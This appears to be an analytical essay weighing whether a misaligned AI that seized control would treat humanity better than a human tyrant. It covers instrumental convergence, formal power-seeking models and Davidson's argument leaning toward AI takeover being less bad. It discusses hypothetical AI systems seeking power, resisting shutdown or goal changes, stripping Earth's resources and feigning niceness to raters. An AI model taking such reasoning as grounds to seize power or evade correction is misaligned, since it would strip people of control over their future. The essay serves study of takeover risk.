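# Whether misaligned AI would treat humanity better than human tyrants

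## The question and what counts as better treatment

Advanced artificial intelligence could lead to lasting rule over the whole world in two ways. An AI could escape human control and take power itself, or it could stay obedient and be used by one person or a small group to take power over everyone else. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, worry about both. Some methods that make an AI more obedient also make it more useful to a would-be dictator. It is a separate question which outcome would be worse for the people living under it.

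An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. Some people who fear human tyranny reason that if no human controls the AI, no human can use it to oppress anyone, so people end up freer than they would be under a ruler who commands one. The first part of this argument is mostly right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that operators cannot use a misaligned AI to set up a totalitarian dictatorship, because they cannot get it to act reliably on their plans.

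The conclusion also requires that nobody else rules in the human's place, and the AI is the obvious candidate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI able to dominate humanity would have reason to do so under a wide range of goals, since power helps with nearly all of them (the thesis of instrumental convergence). They think this risk is substantial, though they allow that with luck it might not come about. If the AI did take over, people would be rid of the human ruler but not necessarily freer.

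The first half also has a gap. How much obedience a coup requires depends on the circumstances. An AI might follow orders well enough to install a dictator and turn to its own goals later, in which case people would face the dictator and then the AI.

The comparison covers only misaligned AI capable enough to overpower humanity, not the many weaker systems that are misaligned in some respect. A takeover occurs when an AI, or one or a few people, seizes lasting control over the world. A tyrant is a human ruler whom the ruled cannot check or remove by lawful means.

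### Which tyrant?

The definition of a tyrant covers two very different figures, and the comparison can come out differently for each.

Every tyrant in history has needed other people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models gives this as one reason the company worries about concentrated power. It says that people who grabbed power illegitimately needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that the attempt fails when enough of them refuse. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces waiting for them did not open fire. A month later the Berlin Wall was open. A tyrant who needs people also lives off his subjects' work, so he has a selfish reason to keep most of them alive and fit to work.

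Neither constraint binds an AI-equipped ruler, meaning a tyrant whose obedient AI supplies the labour, soldiers and advice. Anthropic warns that AI could remove the old check on tyrants by replacing the people whose cooperation they once needed. Such a ruler can still choose to feed his subjects and listen to them, but nothing bad happens to him if he stops.

"A misaligned AI would be worse than a tyrant" is at least two claims, because it depends on which kind of tyrant is meant. The tyrant could be someone like Stalin, who needed millions of helpers and died in 1953, or a ruler with an obedient machine army, whom nobody can refuse and whose AI might find ways to keep him alive or carry out his orders after his death. Two people with different tyrants in mind could accept the same facts about AI and still give opposite answers. Tyrants also vary in character, from a vain and lazy autocrat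 to a sadist with a list of enemies, and misaligned AIs could differ from one another by at least as much.

### Five measures of treatment

"Better treatment" needs breaking up too. Five things matter, and a regime can do well on some of them and terribly on others:

- Survival is whether people stay alive.
- Suffering covers pain, fear and want among those who do.
- Rights are protections that those in power respect even when breaking them would pay. A ruler who spares people only because he has no use for hurting them has given them no rights.
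- Influence is the ability of people to change what those in power do.
- Recovery is the chance that people later get out from under the regime. When that chance falls to nothing, the result is lock-in, a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change.

We can try them on a familiar dictatorship, East Germany between 1961, when the regime built the Berlin Wall, and 1989, when it collapsed.

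| Measure | East Germany, 1961–1989 |
|---|---|
| Survival | Nearly everyone lived, though border guards killed people who tried to leave |
| Suffering | Prison for a minority of critics, fear of the secret police for many more, a tolerable material life for most |
| Rights | Few: the state opened letters, jailed dissidents and kept its citizens from leaving |
| Influence | Little: voters faced a single approved list, though a complaint about a flat or a leaking roof might get an answer |
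| Recovery | Good, as it turned out: the regime fell, and free elections followed in March 1990 |

A reader who looked only at the first row would think the country fairly well run, while one who looked only at the third would call it a prison. The last row is the hardest to fill in while a regime is still in power (few people in 1985 expected the Wall to open within five years). It may also matter most, because it determines how long the conditions in the other rows continue. Suppose a harsh regime does ten units of harm a year and falls after forty years, for a total of 400. A milder regime that does one unit a year and never ends would reach the same total after 400 years and then exceed it.

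If the East German leadership had had an obedient AI instead of guards and informers, the first four rows could stay the same, but the fifth would probably change. The protests in Leipzig ended peacefully because armed men and their commanders held back.

### Freedom under a master who leaves people alone

None of the five rows is called "freedom", the benefit claimed in the liberation argument, because the word has at least two meanings here. If an AI took power and then left people alone, they would be free in one sense but not in the other.

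On the first conception, which Isaiah Berlin made famous as "negative" liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philip Pettit has done more than any other philosopher to develop a rival, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism* explains with a standard example. A master has the legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he happens to be well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a brutal master. A slave would also become freer by learning to read his master's moods and stay out of trouble. Many people would grant that this slave is better off but deny that he is any freer.

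Pettit's alternative is freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person is free to the extent that nobody can arbitrarily interfere in their affairs, where "arbitrarily" means roughly that the people affected do not control how the power is used. The kind master has this power even when he treats his slaves well. They would be freer if a change in law or custom took it away from him.

A misaligned AI that took over would be in the master's place. Suppose it wanted nothing from people and ignored them. If freedom is non-interference, people under it would be free, perhaps freer than the citizens of a democracy, who pay taxes and obey planning rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a colony revolts against an empire that has neglected it and wins. The new self-governing state then passes more laws than the empire did. On the non-interference view,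 the colonists are less free after independence.

If freedom is non-domination, the same people lost their freedom when the AI became able to do as it liked with them, and its good behaviour since then has not restored any of it. Robert Sparrow (2023) makes this argument about a benevolent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He writes that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' capacity to overthrow it, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. In his view, people would be its pets even if it treated them kindly. If he is right about a friendly AI, his argument also applies to a misaligned one.

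The liberation argument can succeed only on the first meaning, and only for as long as the AI leaves people alone. On the second, the AI and the AI-equipped ruler rank equally, since people can restrain neither. Historical tyrants arguably rank slightly better than both, because domination comes in degrees and a ruler whose soldiers may disobey him has less uncontrolled power than one whose soldiers cannot.

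One complaint about Pettit's view, which goes back to William Paley in 1785, is that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference. On this account, the kind master is a problem because he might change, or die and leave the estate to his son. Pettit answers that there is more than one way to make interference unlikely, and that people have reason to care which. A master who becomes kinder still has power over his slaves, and they want him to have less of it. If the critics are right, the AI should be judged only by how likely it is to keep leaving people alone, whereas on Pettit's view even certainty that it would do so is not enough.

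*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) raises a different objection to Sparrow's argument. A perfectly good God could also interfere in people's choices at will, and nobody could remove God from power either. If Sparrow's argument is sound, it therefore gives everyone a reason to hope that God does not exist. People who hope that God does exist must reject one of its premises. This is a fair objection to Sparrow, but it gives little support to the liberation argument, because the comparison applies only to a being at least as good as a friendly AI, and nobody has grounds to assume that a misaligned AI would be that good.

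Non-interference still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always under known and properly controlled rules. Its members have no master, but hardly anyone would want to live there. The five measures cover interference mostly as suffering, and domination as missing rights and as influence that depends on pleasing the master.

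### Power over people, and power to live well

Writers on AI risk speak of "disempowerment" more often than of lost freedom, and they use the word to mean several things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates these meanings by first distinguishing two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things.

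Power-over need not harm anyone. A good basketball coach has a lot of power over a team that has agreed to the arrangement and benefits from it. Bales calls power-over "domination" when it is illegitimate. He grants that an AI that controlled armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in Pettit's sense even if it never gave an order, so he focuses mostly on whether it would actively use that position. He calls the loss of power-to "incapacitation", by which he mainly means losing the capacity to get food and shelter, form ties with others and build a decent life. His third form, "disenfranchisement", is the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation.

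He uses these distinctions to rebut a quick argument that if AIs gain power, humans must lose it. Power-over is always held over somebody, but one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing out. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich, for example, and the patients gain as well. The usual reasons for expecting an AI to seek power are reasons for it to seek power-to, so the quick argument depends on conflating the two kinds of power.

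Bales finds two better arguments. The first is that an AI might want power over people because their labour is useful to it or their resistance could threaten it. This requires what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the AI is strong enough to command humans but weak enough to need them or worry about them. It also requires that force serve the AI better than trade, which is often not the case between human nations. The second argument doesn't depend on this zone. An AI that takes land, energy and materials for its own purposes can leave people without the means to live, even if it pays them no attention. Whether it would do so depends on the scope of its goals. An AI that wants as much of something as possible, for ever, has a use for everything, while one with a limited, short-term goal has little use for the whole planet. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly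 strong if the AI is vastly capable and its goals are unbounded, but that the existing arguments for expecting such an AI are speculative. This leaves a little room for the liberation argument, but only for AIs with modest goals.

The AI and the tyrant differ most on disenfranchisement. Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation, so humanity is not disenfranchised under a tyrant, even if everyone else takes orders. An AI takeover could disenfranchise humanity while leaving people well off. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which no human has a say. Humanity would then have lost nearly all of its possible future, even if everyone on Earth lived well. A person who cares most about what humanity makes of the universe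 could prefer the tyrant, at least if he or his successors might one day improve, while someone thinking of her own children could prefer the AI. The first person is worried about disempowerment, meaning the loss of humanity's influence over its own future. The influence in the five measures is that of ordinary people, who can lose all of it to a tyrant without humanity being disempowered.

### "Strictly worse" and "worse in expectation"

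The claim that a misaligned AI would be worse than a tyrant could mean either of two things, which require different evidence.

The AI is strictly worse than the tyrant if it does no better on any of the five measures and does worse on at least one. A single counterexample would disprove the claim that every misaligned AI is strictly worse than every tyrant. Suppose an AI kills everyone quickly and painlessly, while a tyrant keeps his enemies alive to torture them. The AI is far worse on survival, but the tyrant is worse on suffering, so the claim is false, however rare such tyrants may be.

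The AI is worse in expectation if its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, are worse on average. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and value *vᵢ*, the expected value is the sum of the products *pᵢvᵢ*. The torturer does not refute the claim that the AI is worse in expectation, because he is one term in the sum.

In an invented example, extinction is worth 0, a good present-day life is worth 100, and lives worse than death have negative values. A misaligned AI has a 70% chance of killing everyone and a 30% chance of leaving people in comfort without influence, worth 80, so its expected value is 0.3 × 80 = 24. A tyrant has a 90% chance of running an ordinary dictatorship, worth 50, and a 10% chance of mass torture, worth −100, so his expected value is 45 − 10 = 35. The AI is worse in expectation, although the worst single outcome is possible only under the tyrant. If the torture is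 worth −300 instead, the tyrant's expected value drops to 45 − 30 = 15, which makes him worse than the AI even though the probabilities are the same.

Unlike the strict claim, the claim about expectation requires probabilities and a way to weigh goods such as survival and rights against each other. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many years of living under secret police are as bad as one death.

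A person can sometimes decide without knowing the odds. Luck imagines a flight on which the worst outcome is a crash and the best is a hijacking that everyone survives after a traumatic few days. A sensible passenger stays at home without asking how likely the crash is. Luck adds in a footnote that this holds only if the other options are not worse. People who would accept a misaligned AI to escape a tyrant believe the tyrant is worse, so they need the odds for both the AI and the tyrant.

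## The case that a misaligned AI would be worse than any tyrant

People who think a misaligned AI would be worse than any tyrant mostly don't expect it to be cruel. They expect it to want something that has nothing to do with people, and to find people in the way. The argument runs in four steps:

1. If an AI has an open-ended goal, more resources and more power help it to achieve that goal.
2. Humans hold resources, and they could interfere with the AI by switching it off or changing its goals.
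3. An AI that can disempower humans cheaply therefore gains by doing so.
4. Nothing in its goals favours leaving people rights or influence, so it leaves them none.

An open-ended goal has no limit in time or space. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the example of "maximize pleasure", in contrast to "have fun tonight".

Steve Omohundro gave the original version of the first three steps in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that most highly capable AI systems, whatever their design, would have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, for example, would expect fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it or gave it a new goal, and more if it had more metal and energy. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called this pattern instrumental convergence. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis,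 which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This thesis supports the fourth step, because it implies that an AI would not come to care about people just by becoming more intelligent.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that calculates the digits of pi. Bostrom allows that such an AI might serve human welfare for as long as this was the best way to get more digits. But once it expected more digits from destroying the human species, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

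Eliezer Yudkowsky is blunter than Bostrom, who hedges most of his claims. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Yudkowsky as writing in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same claim. On this view, the AI could kill everyone without hating anyone, because it would have another use for the atoms in their bodies.

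### A model of an indifferent agent

The third step depends on how much the AI would gain from a takeover compared with what it would have to spend. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled this comparison mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. The agent assigns a value *Uᵢ(sᵢ)* to the state *sᵢ* of each region *i*, and its total utility is the sum of these values at the end of history. It picks the feasible plan that makes this sum largest. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, and the agent can spend resources from one region in another. The agent is indifferent to a region if *Uᵢ* is the same for every state of that region.

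Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to the region where humans live. They prove that the agent takes resources from that region under every optimal plan if doing so lets it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, even after replacing whatever it spent to get them. They then extend the result to an agent that cares a little about the region. That agent still takes the resources whenever the gain in its score elsewhere is greater than the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states of the region.

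Suppose an agent can reach a utility of 100 without the resources in region *h* and 130 with them, a gain of 30. An indifferent agent has a Δ of 0 and takes the resources. An agent with a Δ of 10 has some concern for the people there but still takes the resources. At a Δ of 50, the theorem no longer determines what the agent will do, and the agent may leave the region alone if it likes the region as it is.

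The energy needed to seize a region can also protect the people in it. Suppose region *h* holds 100 units of energy and seizing it takes 20. The agent would gain 80 units, so it seizes the region. If people can resist well enough to raise the energy needed to 120, the agent would lose 20 units, so it stays out. Now suppose people also offer a trade that would leave the agent 30 units better off. The agent ignores the offer if it would gain 80 units by seizing the region, but accepts if it would lose 20. In the model, the agent cooperates only as long as cooperation yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result against Waser, who had argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation serves almost any goal.

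Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler, who expected powerful AIs to leave humanity alone because space has so many resources. An AI could take the resources of both space and Earth. Earth is safe only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields, and the yield is large. They roughly estimate that each square metre of land receives 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, equal to about ten days of that sunlight. Most of the long-run gain would therefore come from the land, which the AI could use for solar panels without considering what lived there.

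The model also has a less obvious result, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently ruins the cell (marked X). It can also use one unit of energy to flip a cell. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may value them more in some regions than in others.

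Suppose the human region starts as 0110, which is how the people there like it, and the only other region starts as 0000. A 1 in the other region is worth one point. The best plan depends on what a 1 in the human region is worth to the agent:

| Value of a 1 in the human region | Human region at the end | Other region at the end | Agent's score | Score if it leaves the human region alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
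| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 | 6 |

The pattern 0110 is gone in every row. An agent that cares little about the human region burns it, and one that cares a lot rebuilds it to the agent's own taste. The agent's concern helps people only if it wants for them roughly what they want for themselves.

In the model, people keep their rights if the ruler values their having them more than what he would gain by taking them away, or if taking them away would hurt him more than it helped him. Most democracies protect rights in both ways. A police chief who would like to jail a critic may think it wrong. If he doesn't, a court may free the critic and voters may remove the minister. An AI that had taken over the world would have no courts or voters to fear, and if it were also indifferent to people, it would have neither reason to respect their rights.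 It might still leave them alone for a time because it had more to gain elsewhere, but they would have no right to be left alone, and it would stop once interfering with them benefited it more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge their model's limits. Its agent finds the best plan however hard the calculation, and it stands outside the world it acts on. They say the model cannot show when an AI of limited abilities would start to behave like this. They also say that powerful AI systems need not be dangerous, because the model covers only those that try to maximise a utility function.

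### What a tyrant has in his favour

The first three steps of the argument apply about as well to a human ruler with an obedient AI as to a misaligned AI. A tyrant with unlimited ambitions can always use more land and power. His subjects can interfere with him, and an obedient AI would let him disempower them with little effort. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many humans would take control over humanity if they could do so securely. If the misaligned AI would be worse, the fourth step has to be the reason.

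People who rank the tyrant higher think he is hardly ever indifferent to region *h*. He usually wants living subjects, including servants, admirers, lovers and heirs. He also lives in region *h* and shares most human tastes. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most of the goals an AI might have would be bad for them. A tyrant needs the same air, food and temperatures as everyone else, so in keeping himself comfortable he keeps at least part of the planet habitable. Human extinction would gain him nothing, and his own family would die too.

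Bales says that one safeguard against extinction is that people who care about humanity's continued existence make many of the decisions. An AI that took over those decisions would remove this safeguard, whereas a tyrant normally leaves it in place.

This is a reasonable claim about most tyrants, but a ruler who wants subjects does not necessarily want eight billion of them. He may want his own nation to be great and another eliminated, and several rulers have acted on that wish. His preferences also give him no reason to share. He fits the last row of the table rather well, since he cares about the human region and rearranges it to suit himself. A few rulers also want some of their subjects to suffer, which an indifferent AI does not.

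A tyrant's advantage over a misaligned AI is also smaller if he has an obedient AI. He no longer needs his subjects' work, so losing it no longer deters him from harming them, and their treatment depends only on what he wants.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Critics of the argument mostly accept that power would be useful to an AI. They deny that the AI would therefore go after it.

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what it would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives. If an AI's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, a takeover would only delay the delivery.

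Gallow then looks for a version of instrumental convergence that still holds given this point. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome over any other. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If the two acts are disempowering humanity and leaving it alone, rationality alone does not make her more likely to prefer either one.

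With three or more options, Sia's choices are biased, but not in the way required for the argument to work. An act with one certain outcome is worth as much to Sia as that outcome, which may be very high or very low because her desires are random. A gamble is worth an average over several outcomes, and averages are rarely extreme. The certain act is therefore more likely to be her best option, and also more likely to be her worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia has about a 38% chance of picking the least chancy of three acts, and about 33% and 29% chances of picking the other two. He also finds a bias towards keeping her current desires, as Bostrom predicted, and a bias towards acts that give her more choices later.

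He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He notes that if Sia is highly disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. He concludes that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow deals mostly with one-off choices, whereas they expect the dangerous behaviour to arise over a series of choices. They think his short treatment of such series does not contradict instrumental convergence. Also, most random desires would be for nothing anyone could recognise, and no company would train an AI to have them. Companies want systems that make profits or discoveries, and money and computing power help with both. But training could also work in people's favour. Gallow says that an AI trained for a task may well be more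 likely to want to do that task than to want one of countless other things, and such an AI might pick up some concern for people during training.

Gallow also objects to the word "cheaply" in the third step. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that disempowering humanity should be easy for a sufficiently superior AI, and therefore not costly. Gallow counts anything the agent does not want as a cost, so the claim that a takeover would cost Sia little already assumes something about her desires. If an AI disliked breaking promises, a takeover that required breaking them would be costly to it, however easy it was to carry out. The third step therefore depends on the fourth, because a takeover has little cost only for an AI that already cares little about what it does to people.

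### Moderate power and extreme power

An AI might pursue some power without trying to rule the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that power would help an agent reach its goals. A stronger claim is that agents will probably pursue some power. The argument needs the strongest claim, which is that agents will probably pursue power to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he expects his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

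A misaligned AI could hold back in the same way. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad says an AI would have to be misaligned in a much stronger sense to take over. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that nothing else mattered.

The usual reason for expecting misalignment is that developers cannot reward exactly what they want during training, so they reward something close to it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad replies that no known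 case comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs, and that many involve very simple systems. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused to infect anyone. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far stronger system would do with real power, but it suggests that a capable AI need not take instructions as literally as the older examples assume.

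Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. States seek power, but a state need not destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. An AI might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. The comparison makes the AI look somewhat safer than it is, because a state that tried to wipe out its neighbours would also have to fight their armies. And by Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, modest concern for people protects them only when the gain from harming them is also modest. An AI that could use the Earth's resources to settle a galaxy would have to care about people a great deal to spare them.

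Sharadin questions the gain itself. He argues that if promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, promotion always involves a comparison between two actions. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* if P(*G* | *A*) is greater than P(*G* | *B*). In one example, a young academic has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes occasionally, and 0.1% if he never publishes. Publishing occasionally promotes his goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

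For almost any goal, some resources are clearly better than none, but the argument depends on extreme resources being better than moderate ones. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary, Sharadin holds that pursuing extreme resources does not generally promote a goal any better than pursuing moderate ones. A takeover also has drawbacks, and an AI may do better to work on its goal directly than to gather general-purpose power first.

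Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that extreme amounts do help if the goal is open-ended. An AI that wants to prove a single theorem might have a 99% chance of success with a moderate amount of computing power and a 99.9% chance with every computer on Earth. The extra 0.9 percentage points would not justify a major war. But an AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible might prove twice as many with twice as many computers, and it would always benefit from having more.

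They add that most agents would value even a slightly lower risk of being destroyed or given new goals. If a takeover had almost no downside, this could push even the first AI towards one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute part of this reasoning in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI has one fewer motive for keeping humans away from its controls, though it could still want humans' resources.

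Even if an AI had a better way to reach its goals than seeking power, that would not stop it from seeking power as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare this to drinking water, which may matter most for staying alive but doesn't stop people from looking after their health in other ways. An AI able to do many things at once could gather power while proving theorems.

Sharadin's objection therefore holds up fairly well for limited goals and poorly for open-ended ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect AIs to develop open-ended goals because developers have strong incentives to build AIs that have them. This forecast about the industry is fairly plausible, but no theorem about rational agents can establish it.

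### Agents without a single goal

So far we have assumed that the AI works towards well-defined goals, but it may not. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a system learns from experience which actions earn rewards in which situations. It may end up with many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and no overall goal. People seem to make many quick decisions this way. Such an AI might gather resources in some situations but never try to gather them without limit.

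Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two replies. First, this kind of training does not prevent a system from learning to plan. Planning is the most flexible way to solve unfamiliar problems, so they expect any AI with general intelligence to be able to do it, and an AI that plans can work out that power is useful. Second, even an AI that cannot plan could learn to seek power out of habit, because training selects habits that work and grabbing power often works. Some humans also seek power out of habit rather than calculation.

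Both replies are plausible, but they show only that such an AI could seek power, not that it would seek enough to overpower humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems without one coherent goal, or with limited goals, may be less likely to seek extreme power, and that some misaligned systems might therefore pose a comparatively low risk of takeover. They call their argument credible but think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

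They also make an argument that does not depend on instrumental convergence. Suppose people learned that superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave or annihilate humanity were on their way to Earth, and that every theory about what the aliens wanted was flawed. The aliens might come in peace, but nobody would feel safe. This uncertainty is a good reason not to build a misaligned AI if the alternative is to build nothing. It is a weaker reason to prefer a tyrant, since people who live under one may know quite well how bad he is but can only guess about the aliens.

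### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Writers on AI risk often say mathematicians have proved that most goals lead to power-seeking. They usually mean the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

The theorems concern an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two places and settle in whichever it likes. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these three states. The 3 lands on shutdown in two of them and inside the room in the other four, so a patient agent enters the room in four cases out of six. If the room had nine places, it would enter in nine cases out of ten.

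Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a state's power as roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over a range of possible rewards. If one option leads to all the states that another does, once the states are relabelled, then at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states favour the first option as the second. Shutdown leads to a single state, so reward assignments tend to favour avoiding it.

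Turner explains the results in a post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world of the kind just described. Turner claims only that the results illustrate a regularity in optimal action across different goals. The theorems do not involve people, so they cannot show how an AI would treat them. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

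Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophe. One is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which an AI can do without wanting to disempower anyone. Another is that an agent with more power in Turner's sense is only better able to reach its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales.

Another of his objections replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. He calls this network Dreamland. If it is big enough, the same theorem favours going there. Perhaps most AIs really would go there, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or perhaps a sensible AI would ignore the number of sheep-counting states because they are so alike. But then the number of states was never a good guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

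Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorems count every reassignment of rewards as if it could easily have come about. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If those numbers were swapped he would be a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most reassignments favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. This is convincing about Thorstad, but developers do not yet know the values of AI systems nearly so well, and the dispute is about how far training narrows the range of values those systems could have.

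Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more moderate conclusion from his own formal model. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive use, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. This limit may matter less here, because the comparison with tyrants covers only AIs capable of overpowering humanity, and lasting control of the whole world would come near the top of almost any ranking of power.

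### Lost influence and extinction

The objections weaken the prediction of extinction much more than the prediction that people would lose their influence. Whatever an AI wants with sunlight or atoms, a takeover by definition means that ordinary people can change what it does only if it lets them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are also more definite about control than about survival. They describe the danger as losing control of the human future to far more intelligent agents, which "could endanger our very survival".

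An AI takeover would lead to extinction only if three conditions held: the AI has a use for more or less the whole planet, it values people less than what it would gain by removing them, and it has no other reason to spare them. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance of extinction after a takeover is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 90% each, it is about 73%. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the arguments that it would and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

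Whether the chance of extinction is 51% or 73% can decide whether the AI is better or worse than a tyrant. The earlier example used invented values of 0 for extinction, 80 for comfort under an AI and an expected 35 for the tyrant. If *q* is the chance of extinction, the AI's expected value is 80 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 35 once *q* passes about 56%. The AI is therefore slightly better than the tyrant at 51% and much worse at 73%. If life under an AI that spared people were worth only 30, the AI would be worse at any value of *q*.

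The argument can support the claim that a misaligned AI would be worse in expectation, if extinction is likely enough or life for the survivors is bad enough. It cannot show that the AI would be worse in every case. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about what most capable agents would do over a wide range of goals, so some AIs could be exceptions. Some tyrants are exceptions too, such as the torturer in the earlier example. Bales remarks in a footnote that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it.

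## The case that a human ruler could be worse

The argument that a misaligned AI would be worse than a tyrant relies on its fourth step, that nothing in the AI's goals favours people. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that step in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He takes both kinds of takeover seriously. The human in his comparison uses AI to take over the world, so he doesn't need millions of helpers as Stalin did.

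Davidson published *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* in January 2025 and revised it in May. He calls it a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. In the first version, he leaned towards "preferring AI even conditional on takeover". He leans the same way at the end of the revised version but makes a more modest claim, "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover".

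### What evolution rewarded and what developers reward

Davidson begins with how humans and AIs acquire their characters. Selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors, so evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Society corrects some of this during a person's life by punishing bad behaviour. But nobody can watch another person all day or read their thoughts, so people still benefit from plenty of subtle selfishness.

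AI developers have more control over how a model behaves than anyone has over a person. They first train the model on huge amounts of text, some of it malicious. People then rate its answers, and the developers train it to give more of the kind rated highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Davidson says that at this stage developers reward the model only for appearing nice and helpful. They can monitor its actions, and even its thinking, much more easily than a person's, and can reward it for good behaviour far more often than any human experiences. He therefore expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, as he thinks the models of early 2025 already did.

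He adds that a well-behaved AI could still seek power, since an AI that cares about human welfare may want power to improve it. Such an AI would be misaligned, because its makers did not intend it to take over, but it would have little in common with one that wants only to compute digits of pi. People might lose all their influence under it and still live well.

The word "appearing" is a weak point, because developers can reward only what they can see. Davidson accepts that once AIs are smarter than the people rating them, developers may increasingly reward them for making their work look better than it is. He hopes bootstrapping might help, which roughly means using AIs that people can still check to help check their smarter successors.

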